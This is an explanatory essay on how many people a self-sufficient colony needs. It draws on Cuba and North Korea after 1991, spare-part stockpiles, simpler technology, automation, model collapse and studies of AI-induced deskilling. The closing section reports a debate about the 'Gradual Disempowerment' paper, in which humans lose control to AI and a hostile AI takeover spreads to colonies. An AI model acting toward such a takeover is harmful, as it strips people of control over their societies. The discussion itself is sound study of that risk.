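The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 suddenly reduced trade for two industrial countries, Cuba and North Korea, which had relied on the Soviet bloc for cheap oil, machinery and spare parts. They were still only partly isolated, since both kept some other trade and North Korea also received food aid. Babelniche's *The Population of Space*, a 2010 blog post responding to Stross, takes their trouble supporting a modern economy as a sign of how many people such an economy needs.

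Between 1989 and 1993, Cuba, a country of about 11 million people, lost roughly three-quarters of its imports, and its economy shrank by about a third. Buses and tractors stopped for lack of fuel and parts, power cuts became routine, and people lost weight. In 1992 and 1993, more than 50,000 Cubans developed a disease that damaged their eyesight or nerves, largely because of poor diet. Handmer writes that the country took 20 years to recover from the energy crisis.

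North Korea, with more than 20 million people, did far worse. It had once been more industrial than South Korea, and its farms relied on fuel, electric pumps and chemical fertilizer. When oil ran short, mechanized farming collapsed. Floods in 1995 destroyed crops that the country could not replace, and estimates of famine deaths range from a few hundred thousand to more than two million.

Neither country had forgotten how to run its machines. Cuban engineers still knew how to operate a power station and Cuban farmers how to drive a tractor, but they had no fuel or parts. Cuba also kept training doctors and scientists, and in 2021 it produced its own Covid-19 vaccines while its pharmacies were short of ordinary medicines. These cases are therefore evidence about losing essential imports, not about losing skills. A few years of shortage were not enough to cause a loss of skills, but a longer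 shortage could, as it may have done among the Polar Inuit when they ran out of wood.

It is harder to say how much of the damage came from small size. Both governments planned their economies centrally and restricted private farming and trade. North Korea also spent heavily on its army, and Cuba was under an American embargo. South Korea has about twice as many people as North Korea, a difference far too small to explain why the South became rich while the North starved. A better-run Cuba would have suffered less and probably found new trading partners sooner, but no policy could have quickly given it oil wells, a tractor industry and a full range of chemical plants.

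North Korea has since built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. This fits Handmer's view that a small population can make almost anything, but not everything at once. A country of 25 million people can assemble enough specialists for a few very difficult projects if it neglects the rest. A colony would face the same choice, but there would be nothing it could safely neglect.

### If New Zealand were cut off

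New Zealand is a useful comparison because it is small, remote and well governed. It has about five million people and produces far more food than they eat. Most of its electricity comes from rivers, wind and underground heat. In a 2022 study of island refuges, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson rank it among the places most likely to be able to feed their people after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

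If trade stopped, New Zealand's industry would suffer more than its people. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports refined petrol and diesel. Its tractors, milk tankers and fishing boats would have to run on stored fuel or fuel made from wood or crops. Its aluminium smelter has plenty of hydroelectric power but uses imported ore already refined abroad. The country also imports nearly all its medicines, vehicles and electronics.

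New Zealanders would have years to adapt before most of this equipment failed. They could ration fuel, convert vehicles, bring back horses and keep the power stations going with parts from machines they no longer used. The country would probably become poorer but still have food, electric light and trained doctors, though those doctors would have fewer and fewer of the drugs and instruments they had learned to use. A refuge with a few thousand people would have the same problems and far fewer machines to take apart for parts.

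### Living off stores

A colony's founders could bring spare parts with them. The number they need depends on how often things fail, and failures come at irregular intervals. Turyshev considers 20 identical units, such as pumps, that each last 30 years on average. The expected number of failures over a period is the number of units multiplied by the years and divided by the average life, which gives 3.3 failures in five years. To be 99% sure of not running out, the settlement needs eight spares. The same method gives the figures for longer periods:

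| Years without deliveries | Expected failures | Spares needed to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 50 | 33 | 47 |
| 100 | 67 | 86 |

At one failure every 18 months, eight spares would last 12 years on average, but the settlement can rely on them for only five. Over longer periods good and bad luck tend to balance, so the settlement needs a proportionally smaller safety margin. Even so, it would need more than four spares for every pump in use to last a century. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that pumps do not become more likely to fail with age. Failures would not be independent if all the pumps came from the same faulty batch, because the spares would have the same fault.

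Weight is less of an obstacle than these numbers suggest. The goods that are hardest to make tend to be light, so they are easy to overlook but also easy to store. Without growth, Turyshev's settlement replaces 1,510 tonnes of equipment a year. If 1% of that is impossible to make locally, a century's supply weighs about 1,500 tonnes, a twentieth of the equipment in use. A settlement that could make the other 99% might last for several generations on a stockpile of chips, sensors and bearings.

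Founders would have to pack the right things, though. Handmer expects a few products to become bottlenecks for everything else and thinks it is hard to predict which ones. Bearings sealed in oil would keep well, but many goods age on the shelf, including rubber seals, batteries, glues, vaccines and most other medicines. Many drugs still work after their expiry date, but a doctor with a 20-year-old antibiotic and no way to test it would have to guess the dose.

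A large store also gives later generations little reason to learn how to make what it contains. The store would delay shortages, and a colony would have to use some of the extra time to develop replacements while it still had working examples to copy.

### Repair and reuse

Repair can greatly reduce the number of spares a colony needs. In Turyshev's example of 20 pumps, the settlement needs eight spares because a replacement takes five years to arrive. If a local workshop could repair a broken pump in about five weeks, one spare would be enough. The workshop would need its own tools and parts, and it would not be able to repair some failures.

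Machines that are easy to take apart also reduce the need for imports. Turyshev imagines 100 half-tonne machines, eight of which need repair or replacement each year. Replacing all eight takes 4 tonnes of imports a year. If technicians can fix four out of five by swapping a 100-kilogram module, this falls to 1.74 tonnes, including supplies for the repair equipment. Recycling metal from the broken parts makes the supply last longer, but some is lost each time. After ten rounds, a settlement that recovers 95% of its material each time has 60% left, and one that recovers 99% has 90%.

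All this takes labour, which is a small colony's scarcest resource. Handmer advises avoiding repairs on Mars where possible. Since every worker there is so expensive to keep alive, he would import simple, disposable machines, stockpile them when they break, and resupply every 26 months. That makes sense for a city that expects the next ship, but a colony preparing to be cut off would need the opposite approach. A settlement that had always relied on disposable machines would have few experienced mechanics when it needed them, though its stockpile of broken machines might turn out to be its most valuable asset.

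### Going back to simpler machines

A colony could also choose technology it can renew by itself. The industrial technology of about 1900 is an attractive target because it ran without semiconductors. People can see how the machines of that time work by taking them apart, and a competent machinist can make many of the parts.

This lowers the number of specialists a colony needs, but there is no historical evidence that a few thousand would be enough. In 1900, Sweden had about five million people and made its own steel, machinery and telephones, but it imported coal and cotton and shared in the science and engineering of the rest of Europe. No isolated population of any size ran an industry like that.

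Open Source Ecology, a project founded by the physicist Marcin Jakubowski, set out to design 50 machines that would support a much smaller community with modern comforts, and that people could build from free plans. They include a tractor, a brick press, a sawmill, an induction furnace, a wind turbine and a 3D printer. Many share the same engines and other modules, so people have fewer designs to learn and fewer kinds of spare parts to keep. But several of the machines use electronic controllers that none of the 50 can make, and the list includes nothing for making drugs. The set would therefore work well for a village that can order parts, but would meet only some of the needs of an isolated one.

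Of all the effects of simpler technology, worse medicine would cause the most deaths. Doctors in 1900 had neither antibiotics nor insulin, and without insulin, children with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two. In many industrial countries at the time, at least one baby in ten died before its first birthday. A colony would avoid some of those deaths because it would have later medical knowledge, and clean water, sterile instruments, and a drink of water, sugar and salt for people with severe diarrhoea need very little industry.

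A colony could avoid many more deaths by choosing the technology of a slightly later period. Chemists were producing penicillin in bulk in the 1940s and extracting insulin from the organs of slaughtered animals well before that, without computer chips. A colony with the chemistry of 1950 would lack scanners, most cancer drugs and intensive care for premature babies, but it could treat pneumonia, infected wounds and diabetes. It would also need more specialists to grow the mould, purify the drug, test each batch and make the glass and solvents. For a small group, a few well-chosen medicines from 1950 would probably save more lives than trying to copy a modern hospital.

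### Less room for simplicity without air

In space, even the simplest way of life needs equipment for air, water and food, and some failures leave little time to respond. Turyshev calculates that a compartment of 1,000 cubic metres would lose a fifth of its air pressure in two to three minutes through a hole of 100 square centimetres. Through a hole of one square centimetre, the same loss would take more than three hours.

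Some of this equipment could be quite simple. Heavy doors between compartments work without electronics. Soil makes a good radiation shield, although Turyshev's design needs 63,000 tonnes of it per hectare. Old chemistry might also be enough to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A thousand people breathe out about 365 tonnes of it a year, which roughly 600 tonnes of slaked lime could absorb. Heating the used lime in a kiln could then release the gas outside and recover the lime.

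But simple machines usually need more labour and energy for the same result, and settlers in space would depend on them for things that people on Earth get free. Somebody would have to shovel the lime, watch the kiln and check the air by hand all night. In the formula for the minimum population, simpler technology reduces the fixed work but increases the work needed to support each resident. Suppose a colony cuts its fixed work from 100,000 workers to 10,000 by giving up its most complicated industries. If half the residents work and supporting each resident still takes 0.40 of a worker, the minimum population falls from a million to 100,000. If tending simpler life support raises that figure to 0.49, the minimum is a million again.

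## Could AI and robots do the work of the missing people?

A colony could escape this trade-off if machines did more of the work. In the formula for the minimum population, F / (w − v), automation can reduce both the fixed work, F, and the work needed to support each resident, v. A society with 10 million worker-years of fixed work needs 100 million people if half its residents work and v is 0.4. If machines take over 90% of the fixed work and cut v to 0.2, the minimum falls to about 3.3 million. Automating the fixed work alone would lower it only to 10 million, and cutting v alone only to 33 million.

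### How much help is "a little help"?

A group of 1,000 would need far more automation than that. With v at 0.2, it has 300 workers to spare for fixed work, so machines would have to do 99.997% of the 10 million worker-years. A colony that gave up its most complicated industries would have less fixed work, but machines would still have to do nearly all of it:

| Residents | Workers free for fixed work | Share machines must do if F = 10 million | If F = 100,000 | If F = 10,000 |
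|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 99.997% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 99.97% | 97% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 99.7% | 70% | None |
| 1 million | 300,000 | 97% | None | None |
| 10 million | 3 million | 70% | None | None |

A little help from AI may therefore be enough for a large colony but far too little for a small one. If F is 10 million, machines would do 0.7 worker-years of fixed work per resident in a group of 10 million, and about 10,000 per resident in a group of 1,000.

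Even 0.7 is too much for people to take over. If the machines stopped, v would go back to 0.4, and the 10 million residents would have a million workers for 10 million jobs. Help from AI is optional only for a group that already has roughly enough people, such as a million people whose industries need only 100,000 workers. They could run those industries unaided, and AI would just make their lives easier.

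Whether AI could do the missing people's work depends on the kind of work. AI might store knowledge, teach, design and diagnose, or run machines, and it is much more advanced in some of these tasks than in others.

### Storing knowledge and teaching it

Storing knowledge is the easiest of the four jobs, and a colony doesn't need AI for most of it. Ten million books of plain text fit on a few hard drives. AI is more useful for finding the right page and explaining it.

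A language model's memory is less reliable than a library, especially for rare facts. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a small model on sentences saying where 2,000 fictional people lived. The model gave the right city for 99% of the people who appeared hundreds of times, 65% of those who appeared a few times, and 31% of those who appeared about once. Le chose the training settings to produce a wide spread in accuracy, and the best models of 2026 are thousands of times larger, so these percentages don't apply to them. But the procedure for making an unusual catalyst may appear in only a handful of documents, so a colony should keep those documents and have the model consult them before it answers.

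AI teaching could do more to prevent the loss of skills. In Henrich's model, ten learners of a skill with a difficulty of 9 would lose about 6 units of skill per generation, and the losses would add up because each generation learns from the last. If every generation instead learned from the same unchanging AI teacher, learners would still fall short of the teacher, but the tenth generation would be as skilled as the first.

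AI can replace a missing teacher only if it can teach the whole skill, and tacit knowledge, which experts use without writing it down, is hard to put into its training data. The early articles on the TEA laser did not mention that one electrical lead had to be short, so a model trained only on them could not have told a builder this. A model that had also learned ordinary electronics might have suggested shortening the lead once somebody described the fault, because textbooks explain what a long lead does to a fast current. AI might therefore recover some of what experts forget to write down. It would be less help with skills that depend on touch, such as judging how tightly to fit a bearing, unless sensors had recorded experts at work.

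Nobody knows yet how well any of this would preserve a trade. People have used capable language models for only a few years, which is less time than it takes to train a weapons designer.

### Design and diagnosis

AI has advanced most in desk work. Systems available in 2026 can write and test large programs and do original research in mathematics, so they could do much of the calculation, drafting and programming in an engineering office.

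For a small group, one system's ability to cover thousands of specialities matters even more. In the earlier example, 10,000 specialities with five people in each required half a million residents. If AI supplied the specialist knowledge and each technician could do the practical work of ten specialities, 5,000 workers and 50,000 residents would be enough.

However, AI that works only at a desk leaves all the physical work to people. If 40% of the 10 million worker-years were desk work and AI did all of it, the minimum population would fall from 100 million to 60 million. Even if desk work made up 90%, the remaining 1 million worker-years would need a population of 10 million. Design and diagnosis also depend on physical work. Somebody has to open a pump, take measurements and test new parts, and a drug trial takes just as long even if AI designs the drug faster.

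### Mines and factories

Machines have taken over physical work most completely where they repeat one job in a place that people have arranged for them, as in mining. Singh's *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (2026) reports that the Chilean company Codelco introduced driverless trucks in 2008. By July 2025, there were 3,832 driverless haul trucks worldwide, 84% more than a year earlier. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine in Australia have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material. If each truck would otherwise need a driver around the clock, which takes about 4.9 people, this fleet does the work of about 380 people.

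Factories have far more robots than mines do. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number in 2018. Over 600,000 were installed in 2025. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat motions somebody has programmed.

This equipment suits large industries better than small ones. One of Komatsu's driverless trucks can carry 290 tonnes. Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people needs about 1,810 tonnes of new equipment a year. Even if the settlement had to dig 20 tonnes of rock for every tonne of equipment, one truck could haul the rock in about 125 loads. The truck would have little to do for the rest of the year but would still need maintenance. A small settlement needs machines that can do many different jobs a few times each.

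### Robots for less predictable work

Companies are developing humanoid robots partly for that purpose. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research's count of more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, so the total is weak evidence about industrial work.

The factory results so far are for narrow tasks. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot from the Chinese company Aitu that separates pieces of fabric for sewing, succeeding 97% of the time with one type of fabric and one category of product. Aitu's general manager says such robots do individual processes well but can't run a whole production line without people. In another company's trial, a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight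 hours without an error.

Small differences in reliability matter a lot in a job with many steps. If each of 30 steps succeeds 97% of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the whole job succeeds only about 40% of the time. The error-free shift is much more encouraging, but a robot that fails on average once in every 760 tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing it without a mistake.

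Robots also vary in speed. The Chinese robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts takes as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker takes about 18. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid that moves parts from containers into trolleys is still slower than people, as a company manager admits in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Slow robots would be less of a problem for a colony than for BMW, because a robot that takes twice as long but works all night can still get more done than one person.

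Robots' main weakness is unfamiliar tasks. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training. Researchers disagree about whether more training data will fix this. One robot, however, came close to loading a sweet potato into an air fryer without training for that task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots from the company Figure completed 56% of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes they had never entered. Without training on a large dataset of human behaviour, they completed only 9%.

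Household work is part of v, so these trials bear on whether machines could cut v from 0.4 to 0.2. A 56% success rate is too low for anything a settlement depends on, but better training data raised it from 9%, which suggests that it could keep rising. A colony that lost contact with Earth in 2060 would have the robots of 2060, so today's failures are not evidence that it would lack capable machines.

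Repair is the hardest problem for a small group, because broken robots create more work for people. If machines did nearly all of the 10 million worker-years for a group of 1,000, each of its 300 spare workers would have to look after machines doing the work of about 33,000 people, so the machines would have to maintain one another. Some are starting to do simple upkeep. According to Singh, the Swedish company Sandvik unveiled a concept drill in September 2026 that changes its own bits and hammers. But these are planned replacements of parts in known positions. Finding out why a pump is leaking, taking it apart and making a new part is much less predictable, and closer to the work robots still do badly.

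### Living on a stock of chips

AI needs computer chips, which are among the hardest goods to make. A colony that wants AI to run its chip plant would need chips before it had the plant. It could bring enough hardware to last for decades or try to make its own.

The colony could bring enough AI hardware for decades without adding much mass or using much electricity. It would use open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with a copy can run them. A model that runs only on its developer's computers would be useless after contact ended. A common server with eight AI processors weighs about 130 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts. Suppose eight of these servers are enough for the desk work of a town of 1,000, and each lasts ten years on average, the life Salotti assumed for computers on Mars. The town should expect 40 failures in 50 years.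 By the method Turyshev used for pumps, it would need 55 spares to be 99% sure of not running out. All 63 servers would weigh about 8 tonnes, and running eight at a time would take less than 1% of the electricity in Turyshev's settlement.

It is less certain that the spares would still work when unpacked. Some home computers from the early 1980s still run, so chips can survive for decades in dry storage. But capacitors dry out, and unpowered flash memory gradually loses its data. No AI processor is old enough to show how it would fare after 50 years. A reasonable guess is that one set of servers would last 10 to 20 years, and a well-kept stock about 50 if technicians could replace the smaller parts, but the group could not count on the stock lasting a century.

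Robots would probably run out before servers, because their motors, gears and seals wear out with use. Turyshev points out that a settlement can last only until its first essential stock runs out. A colony with enough servers for fifty years would still fail if all its robots broke down after fifteen, unless people could do the robots' work.

A colony that relies on stored hardware also has to become able to manage without AI before the hardware fails. In the earlier example of simple industry, where fixed work takes 10,000 workers and v is 0.4, that requires 100,000 people. A colony that started with 1,000 people and grew 3% a year, which is very fast for a human population, would take about 156 years to reach that size. Stored hardware would probably fail long before then, so the colony would have to make chips, take in more people or get by with much less industry.

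Making the hardware would be far harder. If robots did all 10 million worker-years of fixed work, and each worked around the clock at a person's pace, the colony would need about 2 million of them. If each robot lasted ten years, the colony would have to build 200,000 a year, about a third of the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025. A town of 1,000 people could hardly organize production on that scale, so it would have to reduce its fixed work no matter what AI it had.

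Older chips would be easier to make, but they could only run much weaker AI. A small language model with a billion parameters does about 2 billion calculations for each word or part of a word. A home computer of the late 1990s could do a few hundred million a second, so it would take several seconds to produce each word and most of an hour to write a page. That is fast enough for a repair manual but too slow for a robot that has to catch a slipping part. Even the chips of the 1990s came from a large industry.

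### What a frozen model can still teach

A colony that only stocks hardware could keep using the same model for its whole life. Computers can copy the weights exactly and check every copy for errors, so the model wouldn't degrade. Chemistry and mechanics don't change, so its explanation of steelmaking would be as useful to the founders' great-grandchildren as to the founders.

An AI model's knowledge of the colony itself would become outdated. If 1% of the facts about the colony's equipment changed each year, 61% of what the model had learned about it would still be true after 50 years. A wrong answer about which valve isolates the oxygen supply could be worse than none. The simplest remedy is to give the model up-to-date drawings and repair logs with each question, which requires no new training. The colony would then need accurate human records as much as it needed the model.

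### When models learn from models

A colony might instead train new models on its own writing. If residents wrote much of it with AI, each model would learn partly from the output of the one before. Le tested what happens then, using Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The first model in each series learned from about 30,000 words and punctuation marks of a book, and each later one learned from the same amount of text, some or all of which the previous model had produced. These were very simple models that predict each word from the two before it. After 12 generations, the text had kept these shares of its original variety of rare words:

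| Training text for each new model | Darwin | Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 18% |
| 10% new human text | 49% | 47% |
| 30% new human text | 75% | 73% |
| 50% new human text | 86% | 87% |
| All earlier texts, including the original | 100% | 100% |

Le compares this loss with Henrich's account of skills in small populations. It is closer to losing a skill by chance, because a rare word disappears when no copy happens to include it. Le's long-run formula shows how new information prevents a total loss:

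q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u))

Here q is the share of knowledge that the series of models keeps, φ is the share that new human text supplies each time, σ is the chance that a model passes on something it has learned, and u is the share of facts that change between models. If σ is 0.9 and no facts change, the models keep 53% of the knowledge when new human text supplies 10% of it each time, and 81% when it supplies 30%. With no new human text, they eventually lose all of it.

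Le also retrained a language model that had already learned from a large collection of text. When each generation started again from the original weights, the model kept 59% of its rare words after ten rounds of training on its own output. Each restart restored the knowledge in the original weights, but those weights contained nothing new.

Starting each model from the previous one's weights had mixed results. In the test with fictional people, 30% of the training text was new. When nobody moved, these models gave the right city for 65% of people, compared with 19% for models that restarted from the original weights. When 40% of people moved between generations, the 65% fell to 28%, and the models gave a former city for another 21%.

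The largest of these models had 125 million parameters, so the rates of loss may be very different in larger ones. The precautions take little effort anyway. A colony should permanently keep its original weights and texts, and add records of what its own people and instruments have observed. It should be careful about filtering the model's output before reusing it. When Le kept only the sentences the model rated most likely, 5% of rare words remained, compared with 57% for a random half. Testing procedures in the workshop would be a better filter, because it adds information the model did not already have.

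### Would ordinary automation be enough?

Some people think a much smaller population could run an advanced society without general AI. The reader of John Q's post who guessed 500,000 to a million people assumed better automation and smaller factories, and accepted that some goods would cost more. With v at 0.4, a population of that size has 50,000 to 100,000 workers to spare. The guess is right if automation and smaller factories can cut the fixed work to that level, which is at most a hundredth of 10 million.

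Ordinary automation has a good record and is often a better choice than humanoid robots. In the Carscoops article, Ben Armstrong, who directs a centre for industrial research at MIT, calls humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. A colony wouldn't always need electronics to automate work. Engineers in 1900 already had lathes that made screws automatically, using rotating cams to guide the tools.

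But this kind of automation saves the least labour in small batches. If a technician takes eight hours to set up a machine for a new part, that adds about three seconds of work per part in a batch of 10,000, but two hours per part in a batch of four. A town of 1,000 people would make many things in batches that small. AI could help by making machines quicker to set up, and the International Federation of Robotics says easier programming is already leading to new uses of automation.

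The line between ordinary automation and AI is therefore blurred. A driverless truck needs software to recognize obstacles, but it drives on roads that people have mapped and kept clear. For a colony, a practical test is whether residents could do the job or repair the program themselves. A technician can read and correct a program that moves a cutting tool along a fixed path, or do the cutting on a manual lathe, but nobody can repair a neural network by reading and correcting its billions of numbers. If residents don't know how to do the network's job, they depend on having a working copy and a computer to run it on.

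This also suggests a limit to ordinary automation, which makes each worker more productive but still requires somebody to understand each process. If each of 10,000 specialities still needs five people, the minimum stays at half a million residents, or about 170,000 if machines also cut v to 0.2. A colony could go lower by giving up specialities or by training people in several at once. To go lower any other way, it would need machines that supply knowledge as well as labour, and so would rely heavily on AI.

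## Would people who rely on AI keep the skills themselves?

A colony could let AI do much of its work without relying heavily on it, as long as enough residents could still do the work themselves. The danger is deskilling, in which people lose a skill because a machine does the task and they stop practising. Researchers have begun to measure deskilling in doctors, programmers and students. The results are mixed and depend a lot on how people use the AI.

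### Doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

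That is a large fall for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. On days when they used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than they had once done alone.

However, the patients in the two periods may have differed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as you would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

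Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI system. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three periods. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was no real improvement on the first, so the AI helped these doctors while they used it but did not measurably improve their own skills.

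Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, appearing only while doctors still use AI for some of their patients. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. The Polish result might therefore have a cause other than AI. Even a temporary decline would matter to a colony, because people would have to take over as soon as the AI failed, before their skills could recover.

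### Learning with AI at hand

These doctors had learned their trade before AI arrived, but a colony's later generations would learn theirs with AI available. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers had to use an unfamiliar library, a ready-made collection of code. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

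Programmers with the AI assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people working alone made more errors and had to fix them. Colonists would need to find errors themselves if an AI system failed.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

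| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
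| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are very small, and people chose how to work, so more skilled programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the two people in the last row also let the AI write their code, and they scored more than twice as high as those who only pasted it in, while taking four and a half minutes longer.

Other experiments found a similar gap between what people produce with AI and what they learn. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), 55 students wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on their code and the search group 69%, but on questions about the work two days later, the ChatGPT group scored 39% and the search group 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had learned less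 to begin with. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that students who used coding agents, which write and edit whole programs, understood the code less well and found it harder to extend.

Even a few minutes of AI help can leave people worse at solving problems without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI to help them solve fraction problems, then removed it without warning before the last three. In their better-controlled experiment, with 585 people, those who had had access to AI solved 71% of the final problems, while those who had always worked alone solved 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%.

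*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the longest study of how AI affects learning. It covers 26,811 Chinese secondary school pupils over 30 months and compares those who started using AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% in the high-school entrance exam and by 24% in the college entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years. If losses build up this slowly, hour-long experiments could miss most of them.

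Pupils chose when to start using AI, so other changes in their lives may explain part of the fall. As in the experiments, how they used it mattered. Strömberg and colleagues found the losses mainly among the roughly 80% of users who seemed to be having AI do their homework. Users who still spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little.

### When AI teaches

AI can also help people learn more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took immediately afterwards without it. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, although a gap that small could be due to chance. Across 14 other trials, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average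 student ahead of about 58% of the class.

Most of these undergraduates asked the AI to explain things. The few who had it do the work handed in much better essays, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI. So the benefit to these undergraduates doesn't contradict the harm to the Chinese pupils. The undergraduates also had a fixed time to study and little else to do, while a pupil at home can finish early and stop.

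The design of the AI can push people towards one use or the other. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with about 1,000 high school students. Practising with an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam results by 17%, but a version that gave hints written by teachers almost eliminated the harm. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tutor that made students do each step of the reasoning themselves. They learned more, in less time, than students in a well-taught class.

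Explanations alone don't seem to be enough to teach a skill. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three kinds of AI help for people learning to program. Learners who had to build, run and repair their own programs scored 68 on average, while those the AI taught through conversation scored 50. Learners with a plain chatbot scored 62, but scores varied so much within each group that the chatbot's rank is uncertain. Whether using AI teaches a skill or replaces practice seems to depend on whether the learner still does the difficult part.

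A colony would also need people with manual skills, and two reviews of surgical training suggest that AI can teach some of these. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies with 268 participants who practised simulated operations, and found low-certainty evidence that AI tutoring was slightly better than expert teaching. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three randomised trials with 281 medical students, in which the AI tutor did as well as or better than a human one. These were beginners learning basic techniques, and nobody has shown that an AI tutor can train a surgeon fully.

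In Henrich's model, AI that makes learners practise should reduce the transmission loss, and AI that does the work for them should increase it. Depending on which kind it used, a colony could keep harder skills than it would without AI, or lose skills it would otherwise have kept. The studies are too short to show which is more likely over a generation of 25 or 30 years. Most experiments lasted from a few minutes to a week, and the longest studies followed people for about three years. Nobody has yet studied people whose teachers had relied on AI.

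### How a skill could disappear unnoticed

Deskilling is more dangerous in a small group. Suppose 80% of the people in a trade let AI do their work, the same as the share of the Chinese pupils who seemed to let it do their homework. In a country with 10,000 people in that trade, 2,000 still practise it and can retrain the rest. In a colony with ten, only two still practise it, so few that the colony could lose the skill by chance.

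Those two would also be the only teachers. If their skills had slipped, their apprentices would learn less from them. Apprentices who used AI from their first day might never learn the trade. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* says medical educators call this "never-skilling".

The colony's output could stay normal while its people lose their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI show much more about how workers use the skills they have than about whether the next generation is acquiring them. Suppose a trade has ten experts, and one retires every three years after AI takes over their work. The last would retire in year 30, so if an apprentice needs ten years beside an expert, the colony must start training one by year 20. At that point four experts would remain and production would look as good as ever, so nobody would have an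 obvious reason to act. Those four might not have worked without AI for two decades.

Counting output can also hide a loss of quality. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese colonoscopy study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI as in the group with it. The overall detection rate did not reveal this difference. The letter suggests that the AI may have drawn doctors' attention to trivial growths, but the study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

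### Could a small group keep to its limits?

A colony that understood these dangers might decide to limit its use of AI, but it would have to keep to that decision. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, argues that people could lose control of their societies even without a sudden AI takeover. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence governments and culture, which would make it even easier to replace workers. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader proposed space colonies as a way to escape this.

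This reader argued that smaller societies can resist more easily because fewer people have to agree. Founders who shared a belief in human work could set their own rules from the start, and AI culture would have less influence on them. Small groups have often left larger societies and prospered. AI could even help people build colonies sooner, while humans still controlled the necessary resources.

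Critics answered that a hostile AI takeover would spread beyond Earth, and that colonies able to survive without Earth are probably decades away. The reader replied that the paper concerns a gradual loss of control, which would leave time to use AI to build colonies. The critics still objected that a colony that depends on AI would bring the risk with it.

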